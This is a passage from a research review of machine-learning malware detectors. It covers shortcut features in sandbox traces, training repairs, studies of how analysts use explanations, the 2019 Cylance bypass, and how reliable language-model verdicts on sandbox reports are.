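Kaya and colleagues tried several repairs that change how the networks train but not their designs. The simplest was to resample the training data. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so common families have the most influence. The old Virut family made up 10% of the malware in the sandbox training set and Emotet only 0.3%, although Emotet was far more common on endpoints. Drawing families in the proportions found in the endpoint training data raised the word-pair network's detection on endpoints from 16.7% to 20.0%.

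Group-robust training, a repair that needs no endpoint data, did worse. It aims for good results on every group in the data instead of a good average, and has helped image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. When the researchers gave every malware family equal weight, detection fell from 16.7% to 15.9%, and from 10.2% to 8.6% for the Neurlux design. They point out that standard tests of the method have fewer than ten groups, whereas here there were over 600, some with unreliable names. One of these, "vbkryjetor", had 13 programs, each of which would count roughly 350 times as much as a Virut program under equal weights.

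A deeper problem is probably that malware families don't separate traces with the shortcut from traces without it, as the groups in image tests usually do. For example, an image test might put water birds photographed over water in one group and water birds photographed over land in another. If every malware family ran in HABO, giving the families equal weight doesn't break the link between HABO's peculiarities and the label.

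### Soft labels

To reduce the harm from wrong labels in the endpoint training data, Kaya and colleagues replaced 0 and 1 with values in between for borderline programs:

y = min( (d / 20)^0.75, 1 )

Here d is the number of antivirus products that flag the program. With six detections, the label is 0.41 instead of 1, so training no longer pushes the network's output towards 1 for a program that most products don't flag. With 20 or more, the label is still 1.

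Soft labels raised detection from 49.5% to 50.6% for the word-pair network and from 43.5% to 49.2% for the Neurlux design. The researchers suggest that the Neurlux design gained more because it is more complex and can fit wrong labels more closely.

### Invariant learning

Invariant learning trains a network to treat different traces of the same program alike. It works in three steps:

1. Collect pairs of traces, each pair from one program. For the sandbox network, one trace came from HABO and the other from VirusTotal, which gave about 15,000 pairs. For the endpoint network, they came from two users' computers.
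2. Run both traces through the encoder, the part of the network that turns a trace into a row of numbers before the final layers compute the score.
3. Add a penalty to the training loss that is lower when the two rows are more similar.

The loss is

L_inv = (1 / |D|) Σ −cos( enc(x₀), enc(x₁) ), summed over all pairs (x₀, x₁) in D

L_final = L_ERM + α L_inv

L_ERM is the ordinary classification loss, D is the set of pairs and enc is the encoder. The cosine is 1 if two rows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If a virus attaches itself to SogouExplorer in HABO and to Spotify in VirusTotal, the encoder can lower the penalty by ignoring the two names and representing what the traces share. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too high, the encoder may give every program the same row, which minimizes the penalty but is useless for detection.

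| Training traces | α = 0 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.08 | α = 0.32 | α = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HABO, resampled | 20.0% | 19.1% | 20.5% | 21.6% | 20.6% |
| Endpoints, soft labels | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 51.1% | 51.8% |

Together, all the repairs raised the sandbox network from 17% to 22% and the endpoint network from 49% to 52%. Invariant learning contributed only 1.6 and 1.2 points of these gains, respectively.

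### Why the gains are small

Pairing two sandboxes can remove only what differs between them. Both lack a real user, and malware that evades one may evade the other, so a rule such as "short means malicious" can survive. The distances between traces suggest the same limit, since HABO's traces are closer to VirusTotal's than to endpoint traces for every program in the table. Invariance was also incomplete, since after training a simple classifier could still identify a trace's sandbox from the encoder's output 74% of the time, down from 94%.

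Removing every difference might not be desirable either. If malware evades one sandbox but not the other, only one of the two traces contains harmful behaviour, and forcing the encoder to treat them alike may discard that behaviour. On endpoints, invariant learning reduced the average standard deviation of scores across traces of the same harmless program from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but did not change it for malware. None of these repairs gives the network new information about the difficult programs that static checks leave unresolved.

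The gains are also uncertain. The endpoint test set has about 400 malicious programs, so the rise from 49.5% to 51.8% amounts to nine programs. The researchers also used that test set to choose both α and the best versions of the network. The rise from 16.7% to 21.6%, about 20 programs, is more convincing.

According to the leaderboard of Kaya and colleagues, the repaired sandbox network caught 69.0% of the malware in HABO, compared with 93.2% before the repair. Developers who tested it only on HABO traces would have rejected it.

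### Retraining part of a network

A company with a few endpoint traces could start with a network trained on sandbox traces and adjust it. Kaya and colleagues tried adjusting the whole network and adjusting only its final classification layer. With less than 30% of the endpoint training data, adjusting only the final layer worked best, detecting about 3 to 5 percentage points more malware than the alternatives. With more data, it did much worse than a network trained on endpoint traces from the start.

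Research on images offers a possible reason. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, added shortcuts to pictures, such as a faint digit in the corner that revealed the class. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on pictures with the shortcut and the others on pictures where it was uninformative. They then compared the errors to estimate how much each block contributed to the damage.

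No single block accounted for the damage. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later ones by losing features that would have been useful without it. The damage was spread differently depending on the images and the type of network, so Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that one layer-by-layer repair will work everywhere. If the same is true of networks trained on traces, replacing the final layer can stop the classifier from relying on "Spotify" but cannot recover behaviour that earlier layers no longer represent.

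### Newer evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the endpoint test on newer malware. Kaya and colleagues offer to run other researchers' detectors on their endpoint traces, but in January 2026 the leaderboard listed only six entries, all their own.

*Trident* (May 2026) tries to avoid spurious features by having a large language model read sandbox reports of malware and write detection rules. The system then discards any rule that flags any of the 7,006 harmless programs in the training set. On later programs, the remaining rules caught 94.2% of malware with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. Neurlux, retrained on the same reports, caught 92.5% with a false alarm rate of about 1.0%. *Trident* argues that a language model can recognise Spotify and would not treat its name as a sign of malware.

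This is plausible, but the check on harmless programs cannot confirm it, because a rule will pass if it relies on a name that occurs only in malware in the sandbox. The rules seem to avoid the short-trace mistake, since the malware they missed had much shorter reports than the malware they caught. They need some recorded behaviour to match, whereas the network trained on HABO treated the absence of recorded behaviour as suspicious. However, all the reports in *Trident* came from sandboxes, so its detection rate on users' computers is unknown.

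## What the findings justify trusting

A detector that catches 95% of malware in one sandbox and 17% on users' computers may be good enough for sorting samples in that sandbox, but not for protecting customers. How far to trust a detector depends on what someone wants to do with it, and each decision needs different evidence:

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Accept one alert | Recorded actions that would be harmful for this kind of program |
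| Deploy a model | Detection rate at a tolerable false alarm rate, on the programs and computers it will face |
| Move it to new machines | The same measurement on machines that supplied no training data, plus intervention tests on values that differ between machines |
| Cite its explanation as an account of what a program did | The trace, for what the program did, and an intervention test, for what the network used |

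### Accepting one alert

In the earlier example of 10,000 programs, a detector caught 90% of the malware, but only 90 of its 288 alerts were correct. Most alerts from such a detector are wrong, so an analyst has to find something harmful in the trace before accepting one.

In G DATA's *Sandbox scores are not an antivirus replacement* (2024), a malware researcher describes skipping a sandbox's conclusions and checking the data behind them. A sandbox may report that a program "logs keystrokes" because the program saved a file of captured keystrokes, or only because it imports a function that it may never call. The researcher then asks whether the behaviour is normal for that kind of application, since games, for example, have to read the keyboard.

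Attribution can save time in checking an alert by pointing to a record in the trace, whether or not the network relied on that record. If the record shows that the program sent captured keystrokes to an unknown server, that is good reason to accept the alert, even if the network reacted to a memory address. Finding nothing harmful is weaker evidence that the alert is false, because the program may have detected the sandbox and hidden its behaviour.

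### Deploying a model or citing its explanation

High test accuracy does not show that a model will work elsewhere. Gwak and colleagues' forest model classified every test program correctly, but only because the logger had lost the harmless programs' file events.

A plausible explanation doesn't show that a classifier has learned to recognise malicious behaviour. The weights of the Android detector Drebin suggested that it recognised spying, but it had mainly learned the age of apps, and it failed when Liu and colleagues swapped the periods of the malware and the harmless apps. Drebin is a linear model that computes its score directly from these weights, so the explanation method was not at fault.

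Even a perfect explanation of a classifier shows only which inputs changed its score. An analyst who reports that a program stole passwords should therefore cite the recorded actions, not the attributions. To claim that the network flagged the program because of those actions, the analyst needs a further test, such as replacing them and checking whether the score falls.

### What analysts and models look at

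*Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) used an online game to find out which parts of a sandbox report people rely on. The players, 72 novices and 38 experts, had an hour to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious. Each report started blank, and players could open up to 15 kinds of information, such as network traffic or the file's digital signature. They lost a point for each one they opened that wasn't empty.

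Experts classified an average of 16.1 programs correctly and novices 13.7. A random forest and a convolutional network, trained on 21,944 other reports, got 17 and 16. The researchers ranked 13 kinds of information by how often experts opened them and by their SHAP values in each model. These are seven of them:

| Kind of information | Experts | Random forest | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
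| Network traffic | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Processes | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| File system activity | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Digital signature | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| File header | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Sections of the file | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Resources | 13 | 1 | 1 |

Resources are icons, menus and other data stored in the program file. Both models ranked them first, and experts ranked them last. The two kinds of ranking are not fully comparable, because experts chose what to open before seeing its contents, while SHAP measures how much each input affects a model that has already received all of them.

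The models relied on a real sign of malware when they used a file's resources. Aonzo and colleagues inspected the reports and found that malware often hides other programs or large blocks of data there. One of the malicious programs in the game did this, but 96% of the experts who classified it correctly did so without looking at its resources. Resources are also part of the file, so they cannot reveal which sandbox recorded the trace.

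A feature that analysts find meaningless can therefore be stable and useful. An expert's judgement is a good reason to test a feature, but not enough to call it spurious. A feature is spurious if it stops predicting the label for later programs or on other machines. Aonzo and colleagues did not test this for resources, since they validated the models on the same collection they used for training. The models may also have relied more on static features because these were rarely missing, whereas 83% of the reports lacked at least one kind of behavioural information.

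In another experiment, they retrained the models on the seven kinds of information that experts opened most often. They then gave the models only what each of the top experts had opened for a particular program. Both models classified 5 of 13 programs correctly, while the experts had got all 13 right. This does not show that behaviour is useless to a model, because the software replaced whatever an expert had not opened with the most common value, which made the inputs unrealistic. With only 13 programs, someone guessing would also get five or fewer right 29% of the time.

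### Whether explanations improve decisions

Analysts can trust a machine's verdict too readily. Aonzo and colleagues gave players WinDirStat, a harmless program that shows how much disk space files take up, which five antivirus products had falsely flagged as malware. Of the players who looked at these detections, 23 of 28 experts but only 20 of 61 novices classified the program correctly.

It is unclear how much the detections themselves contributed, because the researchers did not randomly assign players to see them. They also report that 5 of the 18 experts who did not look at antivirus information made the same mistake, a higher share than among the 28 who did. But these two groups add up to 46 experts and the study had only 38, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

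In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about explanations. The practitioners found highlighted features helpful for checking a model, but also wanted context to help them decide what to do, such as links to earlier events. Some worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts.

Experiments in other fields give mixed results. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), analysts reviewed transactions for fraud. Showing them a model's score cut their escalation rate by 63% without making their decisions worse. Adding explanations gave them more to read but no further benefit.

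*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations greatly improved people's accuracy on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI alone answered 60% correctly. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5%. The people shown explanations accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. In a medical study, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to become more confident in wrong predictions as the model gave more explanation.

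One possible reason for the difference is that people can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. A malware analyst can also check whether a program wrote to a certain file, but has no comparable way to check why the address 0x76520000 received a high attribution.

### False signs of harmlessness

A detector that wrongly treats a feature as a sign of malware can raise false alarms and may miss malware that lacks the feature. Wrongly treating a feature as a sign of harmlessness is a more direct security weakness, because an attacker may be able to add the feature without removing any malicious behaviour. Suppose a detector adds 4 to a program's raw score for encrypting documents but subtracts 6 for a piece of text common in legitimate software. Ransomware that contains the text scores −2 and passes as harmless, even though the detector correctly counted the encryption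 as a sign of malware.

This happened to CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify program files. In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported that the product relied too heavily on certain strings of text, which, according to SecurityWeek, came from a video game. Adding this text to a malicious file often made the product classify the file as harmless, without changing the malware itself. Skylight reported that this worked on over 83% of 384 malicious files. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security warning, adds that Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests.

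Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, confirmed the problem but disputed Skylight's description of it as a universal bypass. The company said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. It had already fixed the scoring on its servers and promised an update for customers' computers within days.

Cylance's repair added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published technique and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed tampering, and advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

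Developers should test what lowers a detector's score as well as what raises it. Explanations may not be enough to find features that lower it, since Warnecke and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP often failed to explain why an app was classified as harmless.

### Language models that give reasons

A large language model can read a sandbox report and return a verdict with a reason in ordinary prose. The reason is easier to understand than a list of attributions, but it is another output of the model, not a measurement of what produced the verdict.

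In the Delft bachelor's thesis *LLM-Based Autonomous Agents for Dynamic Malware Analysis*, Crull (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware. Crull ran 1,082 malicious and 762 harmless programs in the CAPE sandbox and shortened each report to at most 68 kilobytes. The shortened reports kept the processes the program started, the internet domains it contacted and the sandbox's own descriptions of suspicious behaviour.

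The model caught 73.0% of the malware, but only 60.9% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 507 of the harmless programs, or two thirds. Its F1 score was 0.66, whereas flagging every program would have given 0.74. Crull attributes the fairly high share of correct alerts to the collection having more harmless programs than malware, but it had more malware. Adding an "inconclusive" option did not help, because it removed more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

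The model did much better on Sysinternals, a set of Microsoft administration tools that behave more like malware than the other harmless programs do. According to Crull, it treated these tools' requests for keyboard input as clear evidence of harmlessness. This was a bad reason for the correct verdicts, since malware can request keyboard input too.

The keyboard requests would be a bad reason for the model's decision, and they may not be the real one. Crull hid the name of each tested program but not the names of other programs it started, so the model may have recognised some of the tools from those names. Removing the keyboard requests from the reports and running the model again would show whether they mattered.

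Larger models do better. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) tested six language models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, mainly using static information. When the models gave a verdict directly, their balanced accuracy on Windows programs (the average of their accuracy on malware and on harmless programs) was 92.4%. But a simple classifier given only the type of processor each program was built for reached 86.9%, because most 32-bit programs in the test were malicious and most 64-bit ones were harmless. With four more basic properties, such as file size, the classifier reached 93.6%.

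The language models may have used other properties as well as these. Choi selected 300 programs that were hardest for the simple classifier, which classified 71% of them correctly. The language models classified between 84% and 94% correctly. They may have used signs of malicious behaviour, but Choi notes that they could also have recognised product names or publishers.

Choi also tried a method in which the stated reasons determine the verdict. The language model lists claims about the program, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula computes the score:

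score = Σ (weight of the category) × (multiplier for the severity)

For example, a sign that the program arranges to start automatically has a weight of 2.0, and severity 4 has a multiplier of 1.25, so it adds 2.5. A trusted signature has a weight of −1.5, and severity 3 has a multiplier of 1.0, so it subtracts 1.5. The total of 1.0 is below the threshold for all six models, so the program counts as harmless.

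An analyst can see exactly how each claim affected the verdict, but not why the model made the claim or whether it is true. The method was also less accurate than direct verdicts for every model, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

Two further experiments by Choi show why a written reason needs testing. In one, three of the models gave direct verdicts on the same evidence ten times, and all ten verdicts matched for only 63% to 93% of the programs, depending on the model and operating system. In the other, Choi removed certain indicator fields from the evidence, and the share of malware that the models flagged directly fell by 10 percentage points. Those fields influenced some verdicts, but the experiment did not measure whether the models' reasons mentioned them.

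Other evaluations mostly check whether explanations are correct, but a model can describe an attack correctly and still base its verdict on something else. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), another language model scored the models' explanations of detected attacks against the known facts, giving them between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) tested seven language models and found persistent gaps in how they connected claims about malware to evidence in its code.

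Rewriting attributions as prose doesn't solve the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models both to turn SHAP values for energy forecasts into fluent explanations and to read them. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made the readers less likely to detect forecasts based on unfamiliar data. Human analysts may react differently.

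Language models can be more useful for explaining a program than for explaining a verdict. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts work out how two programs functioned, with a language model's help on one of the programs. With help, novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, to the experts' level. Experts gained little, and the model's false statements sometimes misled them. Participants could check the model's statements against the code, as an analyst can check a statement about behaviour against the trace.

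### What to publish with a detector

Developers should report where and when they recorded each class, which sandbox and Windows version they used, and whether the machines resumed from a snapshot or booted afresh. They should also report how they selected the programs, whether anyone used them during the recording, and how many events the logger lost. With this information, a reader could have doubted the 100% accuracy of Gwak and colleagues' first forest without seeing the data.

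Researchers should state whether they kept each field, removed it, replaced its values with a placeholder or renamed its values consistently. They should do the same for the names of programs installed in the sandbox, because "Spotify" can be as much an artifact as an address.

Developers should report test results from at least one sandbox or group of machines that supplied no training data, and from real endpoints if possible. They should give the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, along with the number of malicious programs tested. With only 50 malicious programs, detecting one more or one fewer changes the rate by two percentage points.

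Finally, they should report intervention tests by field. For an invented detector that originally catches 950 of 1,000 malicious programs, the results might look like this:

| Field | Treatment | Further malware missed with values from the same sandbox (control) | Further malware missed with values from the other class's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library addresses | kept | 10 | 340 |
| Names of installed programs | kept | 5 | 60 |
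| Handles | renamed consistently | 0 | 25 |
| User name | placeholder | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a reason to retrain this detector without exact addresses before moving it to another sandbox. Changing the handle numbers should have no effect after consistent renaming, so the 25 additional misses in the third row reveal a mistake. They suggest that the original numbers still reach the network through another field.

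Developers should run the same tests on harmless programs and on combinations of fields. They may not want to publish every result, because a list of values that lower the score could help attackers. They could share those details only with customers and independent testers, but secrecy would give limited protection. The CERT Coordination Center warned that the method used against Cylance would probably also reveal features that attackers could manipulate in other products.
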